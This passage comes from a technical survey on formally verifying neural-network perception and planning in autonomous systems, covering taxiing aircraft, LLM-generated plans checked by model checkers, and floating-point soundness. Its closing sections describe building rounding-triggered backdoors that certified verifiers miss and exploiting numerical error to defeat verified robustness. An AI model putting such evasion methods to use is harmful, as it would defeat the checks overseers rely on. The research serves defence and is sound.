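Some images can be recognised as likely to mislead the network. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues found patterns of neuron values in TaxiNet's last layers that occurred only when its estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern matched 755 images. They used the most common patterns as a guard. The system discards any image that matches one of these patterns and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it stops the aircraft or enters another safe state.

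Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. On these, TaxiNet reported the right heading class for 76% of images, compared with 70% before, and the right offset class for 66%, compared with 62%. In the one-step example, the probability of turning past the heading limit falls to

0.081 × 0.045 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

The whole improvement comes from the offset estimate. The probability of mistaking a left heading for a straight one rises from 0.043 to 0.045. By the same arithmetic, the probability of the three-movement failure drops from 0.9% to 0.4%. PRISM also computes lower failure probabilities with the guard for longer horizons.

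The model assumes that each image passes with a probability of 82.1%, regardless of whether the previous one passed. Ten rejections in a row would then have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. In fog, the real guard might reject every image, so the aircraft could stop far more often than the model predicts.

### What the confidence intervals cover

The probability 0.043 comes from 2,101 images, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different number. Its standard 95% confidence interval is about 3.5% to 5.2%, and the interval for the other factor, 0.148, is about 13.7% to 15.9%. Multiplying the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of 0.5% to 0.8% for the one-step failure probability. Because either interval could miss the true value, the confidence level for the combined range is at least 90%, not 95%.

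Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to do this for the whole Markov chain. FACT replaces each estimated probability with a symbol and derives a formula for the chance of failure in terms of the symbols. It then looks for the formula's smallest and largest values while each symbol stays within its confidence interval. The intervals they obtained, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, were narrower with the guard than without it.

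The formula has to account for every path the aircraft can take, so it grows quickly with the number of steps, and its extremes become harder to find. Within a two-hour limit, FACT could not go beyond a horizon of four steps. In the published code, that horizon allows three movements, just enough for the aircraft to leave the taxiway. PRISM's answers for longer horizons have no confidence intervals.

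The analysis reached even these four steps only by removing every error that did not occur in the data, such as TaxiNet reporting "right" for an aircraft heading left. But finding no such error in 2,101 images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. This error would make a centred aircraft turn left when it is already heading left, so it could add up to about 0.14 percentage points to the one-step failure probability of 0.6%. When FACT kept the unobserved errors in the model, it reached only three steps, for only one of the properties, and took 141 seconds instead of 6. The intervals hardly changed in that one comparison. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that engineers could instead use a network verifier to prove that such errors are impossible, although this would bring back the problem of defining the set of images.

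The analysis, including these intervals, assumes that the 11,108 images are independent samples from the distribution of images the camera will see, and that this distribution does not shift.

### Bright and dark taxiways

The fixed distribution describes an airport poorly because the light changes during the day. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into a bright set and a dark set. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark, TaxiNet classified it as "centred and heading left" 621 times and correctly only 499 times.

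They built a separate Markov chain for each condition, with one joint matrix for offset and heading, so the analysis no longer treats the two errors as independent. A scenario is a condition together with a number of steps, here 20. For each scenario, they calculated a summary with two parts:

- a matrix A, whose entries give the probability of starting in one state and ending in another without a failure
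- a vector b, which gives the probability of failure from each starting state

Summaries can be joined without analysing the chains again. If a bright scenario with summary (A₁, b₁) comes before a dark one with summary (A₂, b₂), the combined summary is

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

In the second part, the aircraft either fails in the bright scenario or survives it and fails in the dark one. The table shows the worst-case probability of failure over the two scenarios (40 steps in total) if the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

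| Sequence | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure comes from a single matrix for all images, as in the earlier study. It is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one. An operator who saw only the pooled figure would not learn that darkness is the main problem.

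Such a table requires someone to know the order of the scenarios in advance. For an unknown order, Watson and colleagues use a proof rule that resembles induction. Let φ be a condition on how likely the aircraft is to be in each state. A solver checks two claims for every scenario: if φ holds at the start, the probability of failure is at most ε, and if the aircraft does not fail, φ holds again at the end. The probability of failure over any k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

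1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright scenarios alone, they proved the claims with ε = 0.01, so the probability of at least one failure in ten consecutive scenarios is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, they needed ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten, which is correct but almost useless as a guarantee. The rule is more helpful when a scenario is very safe. In a second study, on a simulated racing car with a laser scanner (lidar), the model never fails on straight track from suitable starting states, so the bound is 0 for any number of straight segments. However, this result relies on certain perception errors never having occurred in the test set.

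The method is also fast. Calculating the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, and joining them then took almost no time. PRISM took about 480 seconds to analyse a fixed sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly.

The proof rules are sound, but they start from estimated probabilities, and Watson and colleagues do not add confidence intervals. They advise readers to take the high failure probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified. The conditions they model also change abruptly from bright to dark, while dusk is gradual, and they leave continuous changes for future work.

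### Other ways to stand in for the camera and network

The confusion matrix is one of several abstractions for perception. These abstractions differ in what a proof that uses them establishes and in what engineers still have to show about the real network.

| Abstraction | Guarantee for the system | Still to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | Probabilistic, conditional on the data | Images in operation resemble those in the data |
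| Weakest assumption | Absolute, if the network meets the assumption | The network meets it |
| Perception contract | Absolute, as long as estimates stay within the contract | How often real estimates do so, which engineers estimate from data |
| Generative image model | Absolute for the images the model can produce | Real images are among them |
| Conformal error bound | Probabilistic, conditional on the data | Operation resembles the calibration data |

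### The weakest assumption a network must meet

A system can often tolerate larger errors than its contracts allow. The contract for the braking car's perception network required an error of at most 1 metre at every distance. The safety proof requires only that the estimate be at most 15 metres whenever the obstacle is 14 metres away or closer. A large error at 50 metres does no harm, since at worst the car brakes too early.

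Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive such minimal requirements automatically, without using any images. They first check that the taxiing aircraft is safe if perception is perfect, which reveals any faults in the controller. They then let the estimates take any value at any time and find every sequence of true states and estimates that ends in a failure. The resulting assumption rules out exactly the estimates that lead to failure. It is the weakest possible assumption, because the system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy it.

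In a version of the model with only three offset classes, one of the resulting requirements is that when the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, TaxiNet must report "right of the line, heading right", "right of the line, straight" or "centred, heading right". Two of these reports are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. If errors are independent, the error probabilities in the paper imply that TaxiNet gives one of these reports only about 74% of the time. The network therefore does not meet the condition on which the theorem's absolute guarantee depends.

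Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to formally prove the assumption, even for a better network, for the same reasons that images have no specification. They propose using the requirements to test and train networks instead. A network trained this way would need to be right only about the differences that matter for safety, rather than about every image. According to the paper, their industrial partner already uses the requirements to help work out what the network must do.

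They also turn the assumption into a monitor. The aircraft's true position is not available during operation, so the monitor uses only the sequence of estimates and stops the system before an estimate can cause a failure. PRISM confirmed that the monitored model never violates either safety property. With three offset classes, the monitor has seven states, one for each combination of offset and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. It tracks the true position by starting from a known point and computing each command and the resulting movement. On a real aircraft, the guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the motion model, and with an exact model the aircraft could steer without a camera.

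The probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft also approaches 1 as the horizon grows, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true state. The simplest contract is a fixed error bound, such as the 1 metre bound for the underwater vehicle. According to Mitra and colleagues, fixed bounds work in fairly constant surroundings but become too restrictive when conditions vary. More flexible contracts use formulas or decision trees and can allow larger errors in some states than in others.

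Engineers have to prove correctness, which means the system is safe whenever the estimates stay within the perception contract. They also have to show conformance by comparing the contract with recorded estimates and true states, usually from a simulator. Some methods search for the contract that fits the data best among those that guarantee safety. Researchers have applied perception contracts to lane keeping, a farm robot that follows rows of maize, automated landing and formation flight.

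The proof guarantees correctness as long as the network's outputs stay within the permitted set, but the rate at which they do is an estimate. Hsieh calls the result an approximate abstraction because the real network may sometimes leave that set. If 99% of outputs conform and errors are independent, every output in a run of 100 images will conform only about 37% of the time. The proof does not cover the other runs, though many of them may be safe. Watson and colleagues point out that contracts cannot quantify safety when the network does not meet them, whereas a confusion matrix can. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool called PACTI that combines the two ideas. An engineer specifies a minimum probability that the whole system is safe, and PACTI derives a perception contract that permits occasional errors.

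Contracts can also help define the operational design domain. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions and look for a contract that is both safe and consistent with the data. If they find none, they narrow the range and try again. For automated landing, this produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle.

### Generated images inside the proof

The methods so far leave images out of the proof. Another method that Mitra and colleagues survey includes them by using a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images from examples. Its generator takes the aircraft's position and a few extra numbers for variations in appearance, and outputs an image that the camera might take there. The set X, which had no formula, becomes the set of all images the generator can produce from these inputs. If engineers connect the generator to the network that steers the aircraft,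 the combined network has only a few inputs with simple ranges, so existing closed-loop verifiers can handle it.

The proof then covers the actual weights of the controller network, which a confusion matrix or a contract does not. It holds for every image the generator can produce, but does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce, such as one with snow on the taxiway if the training images showed none. The method's developers therefore measure how much of a set of real images the generator covers, which gives an estimate from data rather than a proof. Size is also a problem, because the verifier has to analyse the generator as well as the controller.

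Engineers can instead model the camera's geometry. One method represents a road scene as triangles and calculates the image from any position. It divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions where the camera produces identical images, then follows each region through the control loop. The guarantee is absolute for that scene and camera. But the largest scenes had only about 800 triangle edges, and verifying them took around an hour. A real street would require far more detail, and a new scene for every change of light.

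### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction uses a sample of a network's errors to bound its error on a new image with a chosen probability. In its basic form, engineers run the network on n calibration images with known positions and measure the errors. The kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, is a bound that holds with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 999 images and α = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest error. If it is 1.4 metres, there is at least a 99% probability that the network's error on a new image from the same source is at most 1.4 metres. The method works for any network and any distribution of errors.

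A controller can then treat the estimate as a region, here 1.4 metres in each direction, and choose only actions that are safe throughout it. Mitra and colleagues report a study that combined conformal prediction with barrier functions in this way. The method guaranteed safety with 75% probability for a simulated racing car with noisy lidar readings. They note that it would also work with a camera, given enough calibration data, for instance from a simulator.

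Over long runs, each error bound must hold with much higher probability. If each of 100 estimates has up to a 1% chance of exceeding its bound, the chances add up to 100%, so without further assumptions they guarantee nothing about the whole run. Guaranteeing safety with 95% probability over 100 images this way requires α = 0.0005 for each image, and therefore at least 1,999 calibration images. With that minimum, the bound is the largest error in the sample, which may be too large for the controller to do anything useful.

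The 99% is an average, so a network could satisfy it and still make all its large errors near the edge of the taxiway, where they are most dangerous. In a closed loop, the network's errors can steer the aircraft towards that edge, so those positions may be more common in operation than in the calibration set. Calibrating separately for each class of position would reduce this problem, but it would require enough labelled images from positions that a well-controlled aircraft rarely reaches.

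## Architectures that contain language models and other foundation models

A foundation model is a very large neural network trained on broad data so that it can perform many different tasks. In a robot, a language model can turn the instruction "go to the lounge and bring the backpack" into a plan in words. A vision-language-action model converts camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

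### Why proofs about small controllers do not carry over

The networks in the closed-loop competition had at most a thousand neurons, and the tools struggled to analyze the behavior of some of them over even ten seconds. Foundation models have billions of parameters, and their size is only one of the obstacles to verifying them.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word and usually samples from these probabilities, so the same instruction can produce different plans. Because the probabilities are never zero, the model can in principle produce any plan unless engineers exclude the unlikely words, and the property "it never proposes an unsafe plan" is then false. Engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, but a proof would still have to cover every input. ACAS Xu has five inputs with known ranges, whereas a language model accepts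 any text, and no formula describes the set of all instructions that people might give.

The correct output is also hard to define. TaxiNet's estimate is right if it matches the aircraft's true offset, but many plans could satisfy "select a safe landing site". Zheng and colleagues point out that such a phrase becomes precise only when someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the operating conditions. A confusion matrix works for classifiers of any size, but it is of little use here because it requires a short list of possible outputs and a known right answer for each input.

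### Verifying what surrounds the model

Zheng and colleagues advise engineers not to base a safety argument on a proof about the foundation model. In their Foundation Model Assurance Stack, the model acts as an assistant, and other parts of the system check its outputs before using them. Engineers apply formal verification mainly to parts whose correct behaviour they can specify.

Engineers can verify the symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, such as "pedestrian 1 is on the crossing, 8 metres ahead". Planning and safety rules can refer to this list instead of pixels. The interface between perception and planning has to define each entry's meaning, its units, how long it remains valid, how uncertain it is, and how the network marks a value as unknown. Engineers can also verify the contracts between components, and each translation from a requirement to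 a formula or from a plan to a program.

Zheng and colleagues recommend a cycle they call "propose-verify-refine" for anything the foundation model writes. The model proposes a plan, formula or piece of code, an independent tool checks it, and any failure goes back to the model for another attempt. Engineers therefore don't have to trust the model. Compiler developers have used a similar idea, checking each translated program against its source rather than proving the whole compiler correct.

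The stack also includes tests and a runtime layer that can hand control to a simpler, verified controller. It is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues report no experiment on the whole stack. Most of the available evidence concerns one part of it, checking generated plans.

### From an instruction to a checked plan

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, built a pipeline of this kind for a small ground robot. The user gives an instruction such as "go straight at the traffic light intersection". GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, works out the steps and translates them into a state machine for the model checker NuSMV. In one sample plan, the robot starts at rest and at each step follows the first of these rules that applies:

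1. If there is no stop sign or the light is green, move forward.
2. If there is no car from the left or no pedestrian, turn right.
3. Otherwise, stop.

The model checker tests the plan against safety rules in temporal logic. One of them is

□(pedestrian → ◇ stop),

which Yang and colleagues explain as always stopping after a pedestrian is observed. They give no verdict on the sample plan, but a counterexample is easy to find by hand. If there is never a stop sign, the first rule always applies, so the robot keeps moving forward when a pedestrian appears. A model checker would find this run too and, because the rule says "eventually", present it as an endless loop.

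The failure then goes back to the language model. Yang and colleagues compute the share of rules that a plan violates, and a second language model uses this result to criticise and rewrite the prompt. Other systems return more detail. *INPROVF* (2025) describes an analysis that turns a failed verification into a short plain-language note, for instance on which robot skill violates which safety constraint.

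Suppose the model responds by adding a new first rule, "if there is a pedestrian, stop". The robot now stops one step after any pedestrian appears, and the property holds in every run of the state machine.

Yang and colleagues measured the average share of safety rules that plans satisfied. When they gave GPT-4o only the instruction and the rules, the score on test tasks was 0.01. It rose to 0.80 with hand-written examples, 0.86 with ten rounds of prompt revision, and 0.95 with both. Fine-tuning the model on the checker's results reached 0.98 but required far more training. With the revised prompts, plans for three real robots scored between 0.85 and 0.90, with 20 tasks per robot.

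These averages don't show how many plans complied with every rule. The paper reports the score of 0.86 for 15 rules, but it lists the same score for three rules and 0.71 for ten. If there were three rules, between 58% and 86% of the plans satisfied all of them, depending on how the violations were distributed among the plans. A robot that executes only fully compliant plans would have to refuse the rest or try again. The score also doesn't measure whether the robot completes its task.

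### Mistranslations that pass the check

The pedestrian rule is mistranslated. It only requires the robot to stop eventually, so a robot that drives over the crossing and stops at its destination satisfies it. The formula □(pedestrian → ○ stop), where ○ means "at the next step", is closer to the English. A model checker cannot detect the difference, because the formula is its only record of what the user wanted.

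*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method that checks a generated formula against safety constraints engineers wrote in advance and uses any counterexample to correct the formula. The method can catch a formula that permits forbidden behaviour, but not a mistake in the constraints.

The translation of the plan can also go wrong. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, using PlanBench, a benchmark in which each plan is known to be valid or invalid. GPT-5 translated each plan into a state machine and its goal into a formula, and NuSMV checked whether the plan reaches the goal. For comparison, GPT-5 also judged the plans directly.

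| Method | No verdict | Correct verdicts, where there was one | Invalid plans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% | 0.56% |
| Direct judgement by GPT-5 | 0% | 99.59% | 0.35% |

Model checking therefore made the results less accurate on this benchmark. Most of its errors were false alarms, and it rejected about 7% of the valid plans for which it reached a verdict. Its advantage is that a person can inspect the state machine and repeat the check. But NuSMV's verdict is a proof only about the translation, which the same language model produced.

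Ramani and colleagues also found state machines that passed without fully reflecting the original plan. One possible cause is their encoding, in which an action changes the state only if its preconditions hold, so an impossible step may have no effect. A plan with an impossible but unnecessary step can then reach its goal in the model, while a real robot might get stuck.

### Plans for trucks, arms and drones

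Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, try to catch mistranslations by asking the language model to describe each mission twice, first as a plan that arranges tasks in sequence or in parallel, and then as a set of temporal-logic formulas. An algorithm looks for contradictions between the two descriptions.

In one example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least 1 metre apart, after which a robot arm unloads them. In the first plan, the driving and the unloading started at the same time. One of the formulas required truck 1 to arrive before the arm picks up its load, so the algorithm rejected the plan. The algorithm reports a contradiction only if the formula fails for every timing that the plan allows, so it never rejects a plan that is consistent with the formula. It ignores positions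 and most deadlines. A second tool handles these by searching for a run that satisfies all the formulas.

This second tool reported that the trucks' direct routes would bring them to the same point at the same time. The language model then sent truck 2 on a 37-metre detour, which takes too long at 1 metre per second. Its next plan gave each truck a 20-metre route and passed. The tool's success shows that one run of the model satisfies the formulas, but it does not prove that every possible run does, such as one in which a truck is delayed.

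Dai and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated scenes with four missions each, and attempted every mission five times. With GPT-5, the tool found a satisfying run in 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%). The run also satisfied the original instruction in 123 attempts (87.9%), according to automated scripts and manual inspection. In the other five of those 128 attempts, the formal stage succeeded but the robots did not do what the user had asked.

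For example, after the tool reported a collision in the truck mission, the language model sometimes sent the trucks one after the other. This was safe and satisfied the generated formulas, but dropped the requirement to drive in parallel. Writing the mission down twice doesn't help when both descriptions leave out the same requirement.

Detailed feedback made a large difference, as the share of attempts that satisfied the original instruction shows:

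| Version of the method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.4% | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| No check for contradictions | 73.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| Feedback says only that an error occurred | 65.0% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| No new plan after the second tool fails | 42.1% | 54.3% | 50.0% |

The check for contradictions clearly helped GPT-5, but for each of the other two models the gain was only four attempts out of 140, which could be chance.

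Dai and colleagues also ran two rival methods in a household simulator. One of them, NL2HLTL2PLAN, found plans on its own grid in 85% to 95% of attempts with GPT-5, but none of these plans worked in the simulator. The failures occurred when Dai and colleagues converted the grid routes into simulator actions, so their conversion method may be partly responsible.

### Behaviour trees with a neural network inside

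Engineers can write a plan's structure by hand and leave only certain decisions to a neural network, instead of letting a language model write the whole plan. A behaviour tree suits this approach because it divides a task into small, readable parts. At regular intervals, called ticks, the program starts again from the root of the tree. Some nodes run their branches in order until one succeeds, and others until one fails. The leaves check conditions or carry out actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) introduced neuro-symbolic behaviour trees, in which some leaves use a neural network.

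Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, verified such a tree for a drone on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. When the drone reaches its goal, the tree requests a new one. Otherwise, a network with 1,000 neurons receives the positions of the drone and the goal and chooses one of four directions or no movement. They trained two networks. One chose correctly on all of its training data, and the other on 99.95%.

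The four inputs have 10 possible values each, so the researchers ran each network on all 10,000 combinations and stored the outputs in a table. A model checker then analysed the tree, the table and every possible sequence of goals. It proved that, with either network, the drone never enters an obstacle. It also checked whether the drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal lies inside an obstacle. It proved this for the perfect network in 9 seconds. For the other network, it found a run in which the network keeps choosing an action that makes no progress, so the drone stops and never arrives.

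Both proofs cover the real networks without approximation, and the method works for a network of any size. However, the number of input combinations limits it. A grid of 100 × 100 cells would require a table with 100 million rows, and a table of all possible camera images or sentences would be too large to build. BehaVerify also offers symbolic methods for larger inputs, but these experiments did not use them, and none of the trees contained a language model.

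Even with a hand-written tree, a verifier checks only the properties it is given. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated a published drone controller and found that it does not always land when the battery becomes critical, because an earlier low-battery warning can hide the critical one. The original study had not included a battery property.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Seshia and Wing, proposes formal guarantees for AI systems much more capable than a robot's planner. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. In A, M ⊨ P, the world model supplies A, which here has to cover everything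 relevant that the system could affect.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to prove safety against the threats that matter most. To prove that an AI system will not help create a dangerous pathogen, for example, the world model would have to predict how new molecules behave in human bodies. Dickson argues that even with a perfect theory, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. He adds that a proof about a deployed machine gives little assurance unless people keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it still matches the proof.

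Supporters reply that the guarantee was always relative to a world model, as it is in other branches of engineering. The model can leave uncertain quantities unspecified within cautious bounds, give probabilities, and cover only the system's task, so it doesn't have to predict everything.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a world model can be conservative enough to be true and still precise enough to permit useful actions. The error bound of 1 metre met both requirements for the underwater vehicle, but Seshia and colleagues' warning about rush-hour traffic applies even more to a model of everything an advanced AI system could affect.

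The proposal is more plausible in fields with well-tested physics. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for tasks such as aircraft simulation and collision warnings for satellites. Learned models suggest actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physical models make the final decision. They argue that a language model should never automate a consequential safety decision, because it can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Their results are self-reported and mostly concern performance. For example, they report that the share of aircraft simulations that converge rose from under 1% to 74%.

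The 2025 and 2026 experiments on checked plans and behaviour trees use world models that are too small to settle the dispute. Yang and colleagues' robot distinguishes seven facts about traffic, and the drone moves on a grid of 100 cells.

Zheng and colleagues consider full verification of general-purpose models technically far off. They would begin with tasks that have an independent test of correctness, such as translating code, and later attempt small guardrail models and planners for a single field. They would not require a proof about the whole foundation model before deployment if engineers can establish the system's safety through its other components. But they acknowledge a problem similar to Dickson's. If perception leaves a pedestrian out of the symbolic world model, the vehicle can hit the pedestrian even though the planner reasons correctly. Where nobody can prove that the symbols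 match the physical world, Zheng and colleagues rely on tests.

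## Why a verified model and the deployed system can differ

A correct theorem of the form A, M ⊨ P can fail to protect people for several reasons. A planner's symbols may not match the physical world, the property P may not be what anyone wanted, the assumptions A may be false on the road, the vehicle's computer may not calculate exactly what the model M describes, or the verifier may contain a bug.

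### Proving the wrong property

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) uses a car approaching a stop sign as a teaching example. The car is at position x and the sign at position m. At regular intervals, the controller either brakes or, if enough distance remains, accelerates. The safety property is that the car never passes the sign, meaning x ≤ m always holds. An existing theorem prover can prove this for any number of steps.

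As written, the property forbids the car from driving on after it has stopped. It also treats the car as a point. If x is the position of a satellite antenna 3 metres behind the front bumper, the proof allows the bumper to end up to 3 metres beyond the sign, in the path of crossing traffic. No prover will report a problem, because the theorem is true.

Engineers can catch such mistakes by checking a property against recordings of good and bad driving before trying to prove it. A careful driver who stops, gives way and drives on violates x ≤ m, so the property must be wrong. Seshia and colleagues also suggest specification mining, in which a program infers likely properties from a system's recorded behaviour. They consider an approximate specification good enough for testing a learned component. But a mined specification is a poor definition of safety, because recordings of a car that always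 stops too late would produce a property that permits this.

### Wrong assumptions about the surroundings

According to Fulton and colleagues, proofs about vehicles usually assume that the system has accurate positions for the relevant objects, that its designers have a complete model of what every other road user might do, and that the equations of motion are accurate. Perception errors can make the first assumption false, and the other two can fail even if perception is perfect.

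In the stop-sign model, the car may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (a + b)(aT² + 2vT),

where v is its speed, b its deceleration under braking, a its acceleration and T the time between decisions. The inequality ensures that the car can still stop after accelerating for one more interval. With v = 10 metres per second, b = 5, a = 2 and T = 0.1, it requires at least 11.4 metres. After accelerating for a tenth of a second, the car has 10.4 metres left, which is exactly what it needs to stop. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 17.3 metres and passes the sign by almost 7. The controller has followed its rule throughout, but the rule came from an equation that no longer describes the car.

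A model of other road users can leave their choices open, but it has to include everything they might do. A proof for cruise control might assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. That assumption fails if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. To cover this case at 30 metres per second, the following car would need about 56 metres more distance, and on a busy motorway other drivers would soon fill the gap.

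Designers can instead learn a model of human drivers from data, for example by inferring drivers' goals from their behaviour. Seshia and colleagues warn that such a model's accuracy depends on the data and on the features that designers choose by hand, and they recommend including this uncertainty in the proof. In a convex Markov decision process, for instance, each transition probability can take any value in a given set, and the verifier assumes the worst one. The resulting guarantee is more conservative, but it still depends on the true probabilities lying in those sets.

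Fulton and colleagues want the system to check its assumptions during operation and repair its model when a prediction fails. They demonstrated a learning program called FOSSIL on the video game Road Runner. FOSSIL locates important objects by comparing the image with stored templates, and it blocks any action that would violate a safety rule. A second version, FOSSIL+, learned the effects of its actions and derived new rules that were far better than those based on assumptions made in advance. The experiments were exploratory, and nobody had verified the template matching. A real car could discover an error in its model only after a prediction failed, when it might no longer have room to stop.

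### What distribution shift does to an estimate

Many claims about perception networks depend on an error rate measured on past images. Distribution shift, a difference between those images and the ones the vehicle meets in operation, can make such a rate wrong without any change to the network. If the images fall into several conditions, the overall error rate is

p = Σ w(c) · e(c),

where w(c) is the share of images taken in condition c and e(c) is the network's error rate in that condition.

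In Watson and colleagues' data, TaxiNet misjudged the heading in 8.75% of bright images and 46.13% of dark ones. Suppose engineers test it on 10,000 images, 90% of them bright. The expected error rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.8% to 13.1%. If half the images are dark in winter, the error rate rises to 27.4%. The interval is valid only for the mixture of images in the sample. Testing a million images from the same mixture would narrow the interval but would not account for the change.

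If engineers know the error rate in each condition and the new shares, they can recalculate p. This requires enough labelled images from every condition. For a condition that is missing from the data, the error rate could be anything up to 100%. If a fraction δ of the images in operation come from such a condition, the new error rate can be as high as

(1 − δ)p + δ.

Suppose 3,000 successful tests support the claim that the model's error rate is below 0.1%. If 5% of the images in operation show snow and none of the test images did, the error rate in operation could be as high as 5.1%.

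Engineers can include some shifts in the proof. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a generative network slants images of handwritten digits and a classifier has to recognise them. The property covers a range of slants. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. As with the generated taxiway images, the proofs cover only what the generative network can produce. For shifts that nobody has modelled, the vehicle has to detect during operation that the proof's assumptions no longer hold.

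### Theoretical and practical soundness

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. Networks often use the 32-bit floating-point format, which stores about 24 binary digits of a number. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), it can represent only even whole numbers. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 depends on the order of operations. If the computer works from left to right, the addition gives 16,777,217, which it rounds to 16,777,216, so the final result is 0. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

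A neuron may add hundreds of products, so the order of addition can affect its output. A graphics processor adds many of these products in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images in a batch. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different computers.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware and software. Many verifiers round their bounds outwards, which helps make them theoretically sound, but Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough for practical soundness.

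A verified model and the deployed system can give different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, because the order affects rounding. Consider 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that adds from left to right never has to round, so it computes the interval [2, 2], which contains the exact answer. A deployed system that starts with 16,777,216 loses each 1 to rounding as it adds it, then subtracts 16,777,216 and outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

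Szász and colleagues used such sums to build backdoors, hidden mechanisms that change a network's behaviour. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes such a sum. The network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when the sum has its expected value, but only 0.11% when rounding changes the sum. The trigger is a feature of the computer, so it affects every image.

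They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. A configuration passed only if it refused to certify any of 100 test images.

| Network | Trigger | Environments where the backdoor opened | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Number format | 1 of 2, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Order of addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | Order of addition | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
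| Order3 | A few rare orders of addition | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, the Order1 network got almost everything wrong when it processed one image at a time but performed normally with batches of ten. All the verifiers found this backdoor because their bounds happened to include the harmful value. The Precision result is more serious because every verifier missed behaviour that really occurs. The Order3 result is weaker evidence because the backdoor was not triggered in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover it, since it is very hard to tell which orders a complex environment might use.

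Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that did not come from an attacker. Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, using networks they trained normally to resist small changes to an image. They dimmed each image until the verifier MIPVerify only just reported it as robust. They then searched for the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value.

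The experiment used 64 images and five ways of running the networks, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, the search found an image that the running network misclassified, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. Of these, 32 came from the fastest method of computing the networks' convolutions, which also rounds the most.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify. In an ordinary network, rounding usually matters only where two classes have almost equal scores, so few random images would be affected, but an attacker who controls the images can search for such cases. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did not certify any of the dimmed digits because its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could get a wrong result from it only by designing a special network.

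### What the remedies for rounding cost

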